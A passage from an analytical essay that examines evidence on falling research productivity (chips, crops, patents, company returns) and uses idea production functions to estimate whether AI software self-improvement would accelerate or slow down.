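Changing the unit therefore multiplies the result by however much the level has risen. For chips, the level rose more than a million-fold, far more than the 18-fold rise in effort. Crop yields only about doubled, so counting bushels can shrink the decline for corn, soybeans or wheat by at most a factor of about two. For the whole economy, growth of 1.5 percent a year over seventy years raises the level 2.8-fold.

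| Case | Rise in level | Change in percentage growth per unit of research | Change in units added per unit of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1.16 million-fold | Fell 18-fold | Rose 64,000-fold |
| Corn, seed research | About 2-fold | Fell 52-fold | Fell about 26-fold |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection | About 2-fold | Fell 12-fold | Fell about 6-fold |
| Soybeans, seed research | About 2-fold | Fell 19-fold | Fell about 9-fold |
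| Wheat, seeds and crop protection | About 2-fold | Fell 3.8-fold | Fell about 2-fold |
| US economy | About 2.8-fold | Fell 41-fold | Fell about 14-fold |

So the objection reverses the result for chips but not for corn, where research productivity fell a great deal in either unit. It doesn't affect the drug series, because that series already counts drugs rather than percentage growth in their number.

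Whether research productivity appears to fall can still depend on the unit of measurement when effort has barely changed. Clancy gives the example of American farm research between 1980 and 2008, when total effort was roughly constant and corn yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year. Research productivity held steady when measured in bushels but fell by a third when measured in percentage growth, since 1.5 bushels is 1.5 percent of a 100-bushel yield but only 1 percent of a 150-bushel one.

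Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of changing the unit to suit the data. Crop yields and life expectancy have both risen fairly linearly, but Bloom and colleagues measure yields in percentages and life expectancy in years. If researchers choose whichever unit makes past progress look constant, research productivity has to fall whenever effort rises. The criticism is fair for life expectancy. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold between 1975 and 2006 using percentages, but rose 1.2-fold assuming that each additional year of life takes more ideas than the last. The criticism is less fair for corn, because the percentage growth rate itself fell by more than half.

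In a reply published with Guzey and colleagues' essay, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth because it has raised living standards for more than a century. They say that straight-line progress in some fields, despite exponential growth in research, would strengthen their point, because a constant percentage growth rate would have taken even more research. On chips, they ask whether anyone really believes that the number of researchers behind Moore's law, adjusted for quality, was the same in 1975 and 2005.

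The reply is a good defence of the claim that exponential growth is getting harder to achieve, but it gives little support to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. For predicting progress, though, the choice of unit matters less than it seems to. Doubling the number of transistors in two years took about 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, even if each researcher was adding 64,000 times as many transistors.

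### Patents as a direct count of ideas

Another way to settle the question is to count ideas separately from the growth they produce, as Fort and colleagues do with patents. In their data, research spending roughly tripled after 1977 while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. They ask whether research became less productive at generating patents or patents became less productive at generating growth.

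Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. Research spending was adjusted for prices rather than pay, so the increase per researcher was probably larger. *Breakthrough patents* are those whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, fell steeply, and ended somewhat above where they began. This looks more like a new field opening and maturing than a steady decline.

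Fort and colleagues estimated how many patents the average company obtained in each five-year period after accounting for its research, using 18 combinations of company sample, patent measure and research measure. The number fell significantly in only two of the 18. But one of those two is the most direct comparison, between ordinary patents and research spending, and they say this result gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

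The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, a company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points. But the growth that remains after accounting for a company's own patents and number of employees did weaken. Among patenting companies, this remainder added 8 percentage points to sales growth in 2002–07, then subtracted 3 points in 2007–12 and 1 point in 2012–17. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be benefiting less from one another's ideas, perhaps because the largest firms have become better at shutting out competitors.

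Growth from patents per research dollar also fell in Fort and colleagues' results, and Bloom and colleagues' account could still explain that decline. Research spending nearly tripled, but the sales growth that Fort and colleagues attribute to patents was between 1 and 4 percentage points in every five-year period, with no clear upward trend.

Part of the reason is again the choice of units. A company that obtains 10 patents every year adds a smaller percentage to its stock of patents each time. Fort and colleagues make a similar point to explain why more research need not raise a company's growth rate. They also find that the national stock of patents has grown faster over time, which is hard to reconcile with ideas simply running out. But research productivity in Bloom and colleagues' sense would have stayed constant only if that growth rate had tripled, as research spending did.

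### Whether patents measure ideas

*Beyond Patents*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that patents have long been a flawed measure of innovation because some inventions can't be patented and companies choose not to patent some that can. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that unpatented ideas could matter more for growth than patented ones, and could be getting scarcer.

The stronger link between patents and sales per worker is their best evidence that patents haven't become trivial. But a patent also lets its owner keep competitors out, so if companies have become better at using patents to charge high prices, sales per worker would rise even if the inventions were no better.

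The sample of companies may also affect the ratio. The sample covers only companies in the government's research surveys, and the share of American companies with research spending in those surveys tripled between the 1970s and the 2010s. If the newcomers obtain more patents per dollar than the companies already in the surveys, the average will rise even if no company becomes more productive. Among listed companies, the ratio fell when every patent counted equally.

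Patents therefore can't show that ideas are as easy to find as they were in 1977. Bloom and colleagues argued in their reply, which predates this work, that ideas have no natural unit. If they are right, a patent isn't a natural unit of ideas either.

### Higher returns and faster obsolescence

Evidence from company accounts, which doesn't depend on patents, also suggests that research has become more effective. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, used Census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 to estimate how much extra output a company gets from an extra dollar of accumulated research. They found that this return has doubled since the 1970s. They also point out that if research productivity had been falling by 8 to 10 percent a year, managers should have noticed and cut their research budgets, but spending kept growing.

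Ando and colleagues then argue that companies didn't respond to such high returns by doing even more research, until the return fell back, because research now loses its value sooner. In their model, a company keeps investing until the yearly return falls to the interest rate plus the share of its research that becomes obsolete in a year. If the interest rate is 5 percent and 15 percent of the research becomes obsolete, the return has to be 20 percent. If the return is 40 percent at the same interest rate, 35 percent must be becoming obsolete each year. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research have both fallen since the 1970s, so they conclude that obsolescence must have risen a lot.

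One test of whether drugs and crops are typical of research is how companies react to their rivals. Companies cut their own research when others in the industry do more, and this effect has become much stronger since 1990. One example is VisiCalc, the first spreadsheet program for personal computers, which had more than 18 rivals and lost its market lead to Lotus soon after 1983.

Their results are compatible with falling research productivity in the economy as a whole. When one company's new product makes another's worthless, the first company earns a high return, but much of it comes at the other's expense. Customers benefit only to the extent that the new product is better than the old one. Maintenance research on crops likewise adds little to measured growth. Bloom and colleagues had suggested that established firms might be doing more "defensive" research to protect their market position.

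Returns per dollar can also rise while growth per researcher falls, as in the farm data, because a percentage gain is worth more to a larger business. That may be why managers kept spending. The study covers only manufacturing, whose share of American patents fell from more than 70 percent in the 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, according to Fort and colleagues. Still, it is good evidence against the simplest version of the story, that company researchers find less and less of value.

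### Whether markets are to blame

In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, Karthik Tadepalli argues that researchers find ideas as easily as before but that markets have become worse at turning them into growth. If breeders produced better and better seeds but farmers didn't buy them, yields would stagnate, and anyone who measured ideas by yields would wrongly conclude that the breeders had run out of ideas.

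Tadepalli builds on the 2025 version of Fort and colleagues' study and on research into which companies win customers. A country's productivity is an average in which large companies count for more. Suppose two companies each employ half the workers, and one produces 100 units per worker while the other produces 200. The average is 150. If the less productive company grows to 60 percent of the workforce, the average drops to 140, even though neither company has become less productive. Tadepalli cites Decker and colleagues, who found that productivity within American companies kept growing at its old rate while less productive companies gained market share. Akcigit and Ates attribute most of the related decline in competition to companies that fail to catch up with the leaders in their industry.

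The essay also notes that the stock market now responds less to the average new patent. Tadepalli takes this to mean that companies are making better inventions and getting smaller rewards for them, though he admits it isn't clear why markets would have stopped rewarding the more innovative companies. It could equally mean that investors think the inventions are less useful. The claim that breakthroughs per research dollar have tripled since 1977 needs updating, because the 2026 version of the study describes a surge followed by a steep fall.

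Weaker competition could explain much of the recent slowdown in the American economy, but it fits the older evidence poorly. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research productivity in the whole economy fell about 24-fold between the 1930s and the 1980s, and only another 1.7-fold by the 2000s. The patent data begin in 1977, so they don't cover the period when most of the decline took place.

Markets also explain the physical measures poorly. The number of transistors on a new chip doesn't depend on which company has the most customers, and the FDA approves a drug before anyone can know how well it will sell. Farmers do have to buy new seeds before yields can rise, but American wheat growers, at least, now replace their varieties much faster than in 1960.

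### How secure the premise about ideas is

Measures of science arguably track ideas more closely than patents or sales do, and they are also mixed. According to Clancy's review, the number of papers per author was stable through the twentieth century and has risen slightly since, but several measures of what those papers contribute have declined. Before the 1970s, nearly 90 percent of science Nobel Prizes went to work published in the previous twenty years, compared with about half now. Judging by later citations, the typical paper has become less likely to displace the work it builds on. The variety of phrases in the titles of a fixed number of papers, a rough guide to how many topics scientists are studying, grew for a century but has been shrinking since about 2005.

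Each of these measures has flaws. The wait for a Nobel Prize would get longer if scientists were making *more* discoveries that deserved one, because the number of prizes is fixed. Citation habits also change. But it would be a strange coincidence if the errors in such different measures all pointed towards a slowdown.

The most direct evidence that research has become harder comes from the economist Benjamin Jones, whom Bloom and colleagues cite. Jones found that inventors' age at first patent and the size of their teams have both risen, which suggests that people have to learn more before they can contribute anything new. This evidence doesn't depend on how one counts ideas, but it concerns the time humans need to learn a field, and Thorstad concedes that AI systems may handle that part of the problem well.

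One premise in the inference from history to a slowdown in AI is that research productivity fell because ideas got harder to find. Nobody has established this in the literal sense, and it may be impossible to establish without an agreed unit for ideas. There is much better support for the more modest premise that each further percentage of progress has usually taken more research than the last. Thorstad's argument could rest on that instead, as long as the increase comes from the research itself and not from regulators, rivals or customers. The evidence for this is good for chips and corn, mixed for drugs, and weak for the American economy since the late 1970s.

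## Calculating whether self-improvement would outrun diminishing returns

Self-improving AI speeds up only if each improvement adds enough research labour to offset the greater difficulty of the next. Economists already have an equation for this rising difficulty, and a small change to it would account for the added labour.

### The idea production function

The usual starting point is the model that Charles Jones published in 1995. In the notation of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), it is:

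growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

- A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the yield of an acre.
- S is research effort, for example the effective number of researchers.
- α is a constant that sets the overall pace. It has no effect on whether growth speeds up or slows down.
- β is the *diminishing-returns parameter*. Each time A doubles, a researcher's contribution to the growth rate shrinks by a factor of 2^β. At β = 1 it halves, and at β = 3 it falls to an eighth. At β = 0 it stays the same, as in Romer's model.
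- λ is the *duplication parameter*. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. At λ = 0.75, they produce only 1.68 times as much, because some of them repeat one another's work.

In this equation, research gets harder as A rises, not as time passes. If a field made no progress for ten years, research in it would be no harder than before.

Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in their main results. They argue that deflating research spending by wages already accounts for less talented recruits, and that duplication is probably worse when effort doubles within a year than when it doubles over decades. They also note that economists have not agreed on a value, and that Michael Kremer considered a λ above 1 because researchers can help one another. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) cites a combined analysis of earlier estimates that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding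 research inputs, which favours a value below 1.

### Diminishing returns in chips, crops and the economy

When λ is 1, research productivity equals α × A^(−β). It therefore falls by about β percent for every 1 percent that A grows, which gives a simple way to estimate β:

β = yearly fall in research productivity ÷ yearly growth of A

For chips this is 7 ÷ 35, or 0.2, and for the American economy it is about 5 ÷ 1.5, or a little over 3. The table gives Bloom and colleagues' estimates. The growth rates for crops and companies follow from their other two figures.

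| Case | Yearly change in research productivity | Yearly growth of A | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | −6.8% | 35% | 0.2 |
| Listed companies, sales | −11.1% | About 10% | 1.1 |
| US economy | −5.3% | About 1.5% | 3.4 |
| Wheat, seeds and crop protection | −3.3% | About 0.9% | 3.7 |
| Soybeans, seeds and crop protection | −4.4% | About 1.2% | 3.8 |
| Corn, seeds and crop protection | −6.2% | About 1.4% | 4.5 |
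| Corn, seeds only | −9.9% | About 1.4% | 7.2 |
| Cotton, seeds and crop protection | +1.3% | About 1.4% | −0.9 |

Cotton has a negative β because its research productivity rose along with its yields. Taken literally, a negative β means that a fixed number of cotton researchers would make yields grow faster and faster forever, which nobody expects.

In this table, chips have the mildest diminishing returns of any case where research productivity fell, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the economy as a whole. This is because β measures the fall per percent of progress, and chips improved by 35 percent a year. Each step made the next only slightly harder, but the industry took so many steps that its research productivity still fell quickly.

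Companies could take so many steps because they kept adding researchers. When growth is steady, research productivity falls as fast as research effort rises. The extra researchers were worth the expense because computers are useful almost everywhere. Bloom and colleagues write that chip research grew faster than research in any other part of the economy. In their own data, however, seed research on corn and soybeans grew faster, by 7.8 and 7.9 percent a year, compared with 6.8 percent for chips. This makes the contrast in β even clearer, because similar growth in effort went with yield growth of about 1.4 percent a year in corn and density growth of 35 percent a year in chips.

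### Letting the technology supply its own researchers

In all these cases the researchers came from outside the equation, because companies and governments hired them. Now suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of computers, and that A measures how much research labour those computers supply. Research effort is then proportional to A:

S = c × A

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets up the problem this way. It measures A as the number of human-equivalent research hours that a given amount of computation yields, so software that does the same work with half the computation doubles the workforce. Putting this into the production function gives:

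growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × (c × A)^λ = constant × A^(λ−β)

The percentage growth rate of A rises as A rises if λ is larger than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. When β is positive, these cases correspond to *returns to research*, r = λ/β, above, equal to, and below 1.

Suppose λ is 1, β is 0.2 (the value for chips), and A doubles. Each researcher then contributes 13 percent less to growth, but there are twice as many of them, so the growth rate is 1.74 times what it was and the next doubling takes 0.57 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

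| β | Contribution per researcher after A doubles | Growth rate after A doubles | Length of the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (chips) | 87% of before | 1.74 times | 0.57 times |
| 1 (threshold) | 1/2 | Unchanged | Same |
| 3 (US economy, rounded) | 1/8 | 1/4 | 4 times |
| 4.5 (corn, wider definition) | 1/23 | 1/11 | 11 times |
| 7.2 (corn, seeds only) | 1/147 | 1/74 | 74 times |

If the first doubling takes a year, then at β = 0.2 the second takes about seven months and the third about four. At β = 3, the second takes four years and the third 16. At β = 7.2, the second takes 74 years and the third more than 5,000.

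Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reach the same threshold in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by adding two feedbacks. The first is the direct effect of better technology on the number of further improvements, which is 1 − β in this notation. The second is the effect of the added research labour, which equals λ in the simple case. Progress accelerates if the sum is above 1. The direct effect is 0.8 for chips and −6.2 for corn seeds, so progress in both would slow down with a fixed number of human researchers. Adding the second feedback, with λ equal to 1, raises the sum to 1.8 for chips, which is enough for progress to accelerate, but only to −5.2 for corn.

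With a lower λ, progress in the chip case still accelerates, but less sharply. When Bloom and colleagues redo their estimates with λ = 0.75, research productivity in chips falls by 5.1 percent a year instead of 6.8, so β drops to about 0.15. Each doubling then takes 0.66 times as long as the last, compared with 0.57 before. r is still about 5, because λ and β have fallen by the same proportion.

This is no coincidence. When growth is steady, the added effort exactly makes up for the added difficulty, so λ times the growth of S equals β times the growth of A. Rearranging gives:

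r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of S

So r can be estimated without knowing λ, as long as past growth was steady and AI labour duplicates work to the same degree as past researchers did. This lets Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compare the growth of AI software with the growth of the research effort behind it. Epoch AI puts the same ratio for the American economy at about 0.32, though its own recalculation gave 0.25.

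### Falling productivity while progress accelerates

Research productivity falls in every row of the table above, including the one where progress accelerates. At β = 0.2, after ten doublings, A is 1,024 times its starting level and each researcher contributes a quarter as much to growth as at the start. But there are 1,024 times as many researchers, so growth is 256 times as fast.

During an intelligence explosion, research productivity would fall faster in calendar time as progress sped up, so a chart in the style of Eroom's law would show it collapsing. At this β, research productivity halves with every five doublings of A, and those took about ten years in the real chip industry. In the loop, if the first doubling takes a year, the first halving takes about 26 months and the second takes less than two months.

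This weakens Thorstad's argument that a small decline per round of self-improvement becomes a large one over many rounds. The decline compounds, but so does the growth in labour. With each doubling, research productivity falls by 13 percent while the workforce grows by 100 percent, which more than offsets the loss. Thorstad's conclusion would follow if β were above λ, but falling research productivity alone doesn't establish that.

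A mild β makes little difference in a toy model from 1985, which Ord (2026) recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who keep Moore's law going and think faster whenever computers do. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, then six months, and the total approaches four years. Solomonoff's model has no diminishing returns, so β is 0. With the value of 0.2 from the chip record, the total rises to about 4.7 years. An 18-fold fall in research productivity over four decades therefore adds about eight months. The model is useless as a forecast, since factories take time and money to build and chips have physical limits, but those obstacles are separate from the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

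In this model, A also reaches infinity on a fixed date, as it does in the simple equation whenever λ is above β. Ord traces this to the assumption that feedback is continuous. An AI system actually has to finish building its successor before the successor can help, and Ord calls the time this takes the *generation time*. If the generation time can't shrink below some minimum, A stays finite on every date, however much each round adds. Growth can still be faster than exponential for a while. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up as machines replaced people, settle into exponential growth at a much faster rate, and then level off.

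Progress can still be fast below the threshold, which concerns only what happens after the loop closes, because the loop may start from a much higher speed. Eth and Davidson expect that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. Suppose research labour jumps 100-fold, λ is 1 and β is 3. Growth starts at 100 times its old rate, then falls to a quarter of its previous rate each time A doubles. It returns to the old rate only once A has risen tenfold. If A had been doubling every year, that tenfold rise takes less than nine months instead of more than three years.

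The threshold also assumes a fixed stock of computers. If compute keeps growing, research labour grows even when the software doesn't improve. With λ = 1 and β = 3, growth in A then settles at half the growth rate of compute instead of falling towards zero. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a more extreme example, in which AI research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after it matches the human effort. Even with ideas getting harder to find, technology ends up about 50 times as advanced, which would otherwise take more than 300 years. Someone could therefore accept that returns diminish as steeply as they do in the whole economy and still expect extraordinary technological progress within a decade, provided that the extra research labour becomes available and can be used.

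### How the choice of scale changes β

β depends on how one measures A, so inserting a β from corn or the economy into the loop doesn't show that AI will slow down. For example, if A for chips is the square root of the number of transistors instead of the number itself, measured progress is 17.5 percent a year instead of 35. Research effort is the same under either measure and research productivity still falls by 7 percent a year, so β rises from 0.2 to 0.4. In general, replacing A with A^k turns β into β/k.

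Neither scale is wrong, because the technology level "has no natural units" (Tadepalli 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*). Comparing chips with corn therefore mixes how hard progress was with the size of the numbers people use to describe it.

The loop itself doesn't depend on the scale, as long as one also rescales the link between A and research labour. Tadepalli writes this link as an exponent η, so that doubling A multiplies the labour supplied by a fixed stock of computers by 2^η. Setting aside any tasks that AI can't yet do, progress accelerates if:

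λ × η > β

Replacing A with A^k divides both η and β by k, so the inequality gives the same answer. The simple model sets η to 1, which is correct only when A directly measures the factor by which research labour is multiplied.

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 1.5 on some index of AI quality. Progress accelerates if each doubling of the index quadruples the research labour, because η is then 2, even though the value of β alone suggests a slowdown. Measuring A by the labour itself gives the same result, because β is then 0.75 and r is 1.33. An estimate of β for AI is therefore of little use until we know how much each doubling of the index increases research labour.

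Some scales can't be converted into one another by raising to a power. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress has been roughly linear in Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same programs' odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially.

Even research labour is an imperfect measure, because the simple model treats it as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore has a second condition, that AI must also take over the remaining human tasks fast enough, or those tasks will slow down the rest. Ord points out that the simple model describes a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion,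 but thinks it gives something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent. Ord is right that the model leaves out a route to faster progress, but it is a lower bound only if AI can do all the necessary tasks, an assumption Tadepalli rejects.

### Why drugs and corn never tested the loop

Drug approvals can't be used to calculate β, because the formula divides by the growth rate of A, and the drug series counts new drugs per year. One could define A as the total number of drugs ever approved, so that 25 approvals add 5 percent to a stock of 500 or 2.5 percent to a stock of 1,000. But β would then depend on which old remedies one included in the starting stock, and having twice as many drugs doesn't make medicine twice as advanced. For this reason, Bloom and colleagues leave β blank for both drugs and years of life saved. Drug research, the best-known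 example of falling research productivity, therefore can't be placed on either side of the threshold.

Corn has a β but no self-improvement loop, because corn yields have no direct effect on the number or skill of breeders. With λ = 1, research labour has to grow by a factor of 2^β with each doubling of A just to keep growth steady. That means 15 percent more labour for each doubling of chip density, but 23 or 147 times as many breeders for each doubling of corn yield, depending on which research one counts. No harvest could produce an increase that large. On Tadepalli's scale η is close to zero for corn, so the corn record shows what happens to research when the labour comes from elsewhere.

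Chips are a partial exception, because engineers use computers to design new chips. The estimate of 0.2 may already include some of this feedback, and it would be higher if engineers had used 1971 tools throughout. But people still did the research, and companies had to hire many more of them. Testing the loop requires a technology that does research itself, with progress measured by the labour it adds. AI software is the obvious candidate. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which uses the same ratio r, warns that good estimates for the most advanced systems are hard to obtain.

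## Estimating the returns to research in AI software

To estimate r for software, researchers compare the growth in research effort with the yearly fall in the compute a program needs for a fixed result, such as a given test score. If they have enough data, they fit the production function to both series. Otherwise, they divide the growth rate of the software's efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose a program needs 1,000 hours of computing to reach a score, and two years later an improved version needs 250. Its efficiency has doubled twice. If the number of researchers doubled once in that time, r is about 2.

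Central estimates of the returns to research on chess programs and AI systems run from about 0.8 to 1.9. Most of the ranges around these estimates include 1, the threshold between progress slowing down and speeding up when AI does the research.

### Computer chess

The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much each new version improves it. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho used its record from 2013 to 2024 in *Estimating Idea Production*.

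Stockfish's developers measure its strength in Elo points. To convert points into efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used the project's own figures on how much stronger the program gets with more computing time. By their formula, doubling that time adds 99 points, so a version that is 99 points stronger counts as twice as efficient. This gave them 255 measurements of efficiency.

They measured research effort by counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the shared system developers use to try out proposed changes to Stockfish. Tests use computing time as well as people's time, so the count doesn't measure labour alone. They also had to allow for sudden jumps in efficiency, such as the one in 2020, when Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions.

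| Parameter | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| λ (duplication) | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| β (diminishing returns) | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| r = λ/β | 0.83 | 0.15 |

If the errors follow a bell curve, the 95 percent range for r is 0.53 to 1.12, and there is about a one-in-eight chance that r is above 1.

Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55 percent a year and the number of tests by 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an estimate for r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. This shortcut works best when growth is steady, and the fitted values imply that Stockfish's growth wasn't. With r at 0.83, a 23 percent annual rise in testing can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19 percent a year. In the model, Stockfish improved faster than that because it was still using up easier gains.

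An r of 0.83 would slow self-improvement only gradually. With these values of λ and β, each doubling of efficiency would take 6 percent longer than the one before, so the eleventh would take 1.8 times as long as the first.

The chess data show that more testing goes with faster progress. A model in which testing has no effect fits significantly worse (p = 0.004). Erdil and colleagues ran the same check on Bloom and colleagues' data for the American economy and couldn't rule out that research effort has no effect on productivity (p = 0.13). Research effort and productivity both rose so steadily that 67 years of data separate λ from β about as well as three independent observations would. So the low r for the economy depends on assuming that the measured research drove the growth.

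Even for chess, the link may not be causal, because developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas. Erdil and colleagues found no way to correct for this.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* treats the chess result as weak evidence against accelerating progress, but gives it more weight than results from the other fields because the chess data are the best. Eth and Davidson consider it less relevant than computer vision because Stockfish doesn't depend on deep learning, the method behind most current AI. Both are right, so the best data come from a field other than the one we want to know about.

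### Vision, reinforcement learning and language models

For the other fields, researchers have only an average growth rate over several years. In computer vision, the compute needed to train a system to a given level of performance halved about every nine months from 2012 to 2022. Research effort, measured by the number of people who published papers on the subject, doubled about every 13 months. Dividing 13 by 9 gives an r of about 1.45.

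A single growth rate isn't enough to estimate a model with several unknowns. Erdil and colleagues therefore started with a wide range of possible values for r, from 0.03 to 38 with a median of 1, and gave more weight to the values that fit the observed growth. Ho and Parker Whitfill repeated the exercise in 2025, adding language models. Tadepalli lists their results beside his own.

| Field | What became more efficient | Central estimate of r | Range |
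|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2024 estimate | Training compute | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | Training compute | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | Amount of practice needed | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| Language models | Training compute | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | Solving speed | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
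| Linear programming (finding the best plan under constraints) | Solving speed | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

All the central estimates are above 1, but language models are the only AI field whose range excludes values below 1. Some of the underlying parameters also look odd. The median λ for computer vision is 1.41, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers at a given moment more than doubles the rate of progress.

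The vision and language figures measure how efficiently models can be trained, but the feedback loop depends on how efficiently they can be run, because that determines how many AI researchers a stock of computers can supply. Eth and Davidson point out that if researchers halve the size of a language model without reducing its performance, running it takes half as much compute, but training it takes only a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less training data. If all progress were of this kind, training efficiency would double twice for every doubling of running efficiency, and an r of 1.44 for training would become 0.72 for running.

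Other improvements reduce the compute needed to run models but not the compute needed to train them, so the gap is probably smaller. In image-recognition data from OpenAI, running efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16.

### Eth and Davidson's forecast

Eth and Davidson define r as the number of times software doubles for each doubling of total research to date. When growth is steady, r matches λ/β. They also count new abilities as software progress. An improvement "doubles" the software if it helps AI research as much as running twice as many copies would.

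Eth and Davidson begin with measured gains in efficiency. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, and the cost of running a model at a given level of performance halved about every 3.6 months after November 2021. The first figure leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, while the second also reflects cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. They settle on a doubling time of about six months for efficiency in both training and running models.

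For r itself they rely mostly on the computer vision estimate of 1.4 and then adjust it:

- **Improvements after the main training run.** Fine-tuning, better prompts and software that lets a model use tools all add to the gains from better training. Eth and Davidson think that including such improvements could raise r by up to a factor of 2.
- **New abilities.** Efficiency on a fixed task misses what new models can do that old ones couldn't. They think this could plausibly double r again.
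- **Fixed hardware.** Past software progress took place while compute was growing fast, and researchers needed some of that compute for experiments. With a fixed stock of computers, r would be lower.

Adjusting for later improvements and new abilities gives a best guess of 1 to 4 for the returns to AI software research, and adjusting for hardware lowers that to 0.5 to 2. The estimated probability of a software intelligence explosion is 30 to 60 percent if hardware stays fixed once AI can do all the research and nobody intervenes.

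These adjustments are judgements, and they affect the result more than the data do. Applying both upward factors in full to 1.4 would give 5.6, so the range of 1 to 4 already discounts them. One argument for doubling r rests on Anthropic's informal estimate that improvements after training are equivalent to a threefold increase in training compute each year. Ho notes in Epoch AI's newsletter that Anthropic gave no reasoning for that number. The hardware adjustment is just as rough, and it moves the range from almost entirely above the threshold to evenly spread around it.

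The two ends of the final range imply very different growth rates. Suppose the first doubling of AI software takes a month and λ is 1. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the software doubles fewer than four times in the first year. If r is 2, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last, and the software level in the model becomes infinite in about three and a half months.

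### Which way the errors push

Ho, who co-wrote the chess study, has become one of the main critics of these estimates. He and Whitfill identify some problems that suggest r is higher than the published figures and others that suggest it is lower.

**Faster progress would raise r.** The language model estimate assumes that the compute needed for a given result falls about threefold a year. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho now estimates that it falls about tenfold a year, including improvements after the main training run, with an 80 percent range of twofold to 50-fold. He expects this to raise r several-fold, but it would only about double r, because r compares numbers of doublings, and going from threefold to tenfold raises those from 1.6 to 3.3 a year.

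Ho's range is too wide to settle whether r exceeds 1, even if research effort were known exactly. After ChatGPT came out, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year. Dividing his range by that growth puts r between 0.8 and 4.6. Benchmark scores may also overstate the models' abilities, since companies can train for popular tests. Ho thinks this calls for only a slight downward correction.

**Poor input data could bias estimates of r in either direction.** Counting papers on language models misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as a design feature of today's models that came largely from computer vision. Counting the staff of AI companies misses university research. Ho and Whitfill think university research has grown more slowly than company research, so including it would lower the measured growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r.

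Staff counts also leave out the compute that researchers use for experiments, and OpenAI's spending on compute grew faster than its staff. If software improves threefold a year and staff are the only input, r is about 1.3. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, r drops to just under 1. With the same weights, holding compute fixed while AI labour multiplies would cut r to a third. However, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) got conflicting results from two models of how easily labour can replace compute.

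**Having only an average growth rate could also bias the estimate of r in either direction.** Without year-by-year data, researchers have to assume steady progress. In chess, this assumption made r look almost three times too high, and correcting an error of the same size would lower the vision estimate to about 0.5. But progress may have sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and an average over earlier years would miss that.

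**Gains from better data probably lower r.** GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, the later model should be about a million times as efficient, yet the two designs are not very different. Ho thinks much of the gain came from better training data, which often comes from larger models. In one early case, developers trained a small model to imitate a larger one called BERT. The small model kept 97 percent of BERT's abilities and took 3 percent of the compute to train, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Leaving that compute out makes progress look faster than it was.

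Companies also spend billions of dollars on data, which a count of researchers or papers leaves out. Including this spending would lower the estimate of r if it grew faster than other research inputs. The need for better data doesn't rule out an explosion, though, because AI systems could do much of the work of producing it.

**Some software gains appear only at large scale, which lowers r.** Ho's main evidence is *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs of 10^15 calculations and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. A company that kept the same transformer and only bought more computers would therefore seem to have improved its software fourfold. Existing estimates credit such gains to researchers, but the gains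 would stop if hardware were fixed.

In that study, most of the total gain came from two innovations, the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 calculations, and the headline result is an extrapolation to runs 100,000 times larger.

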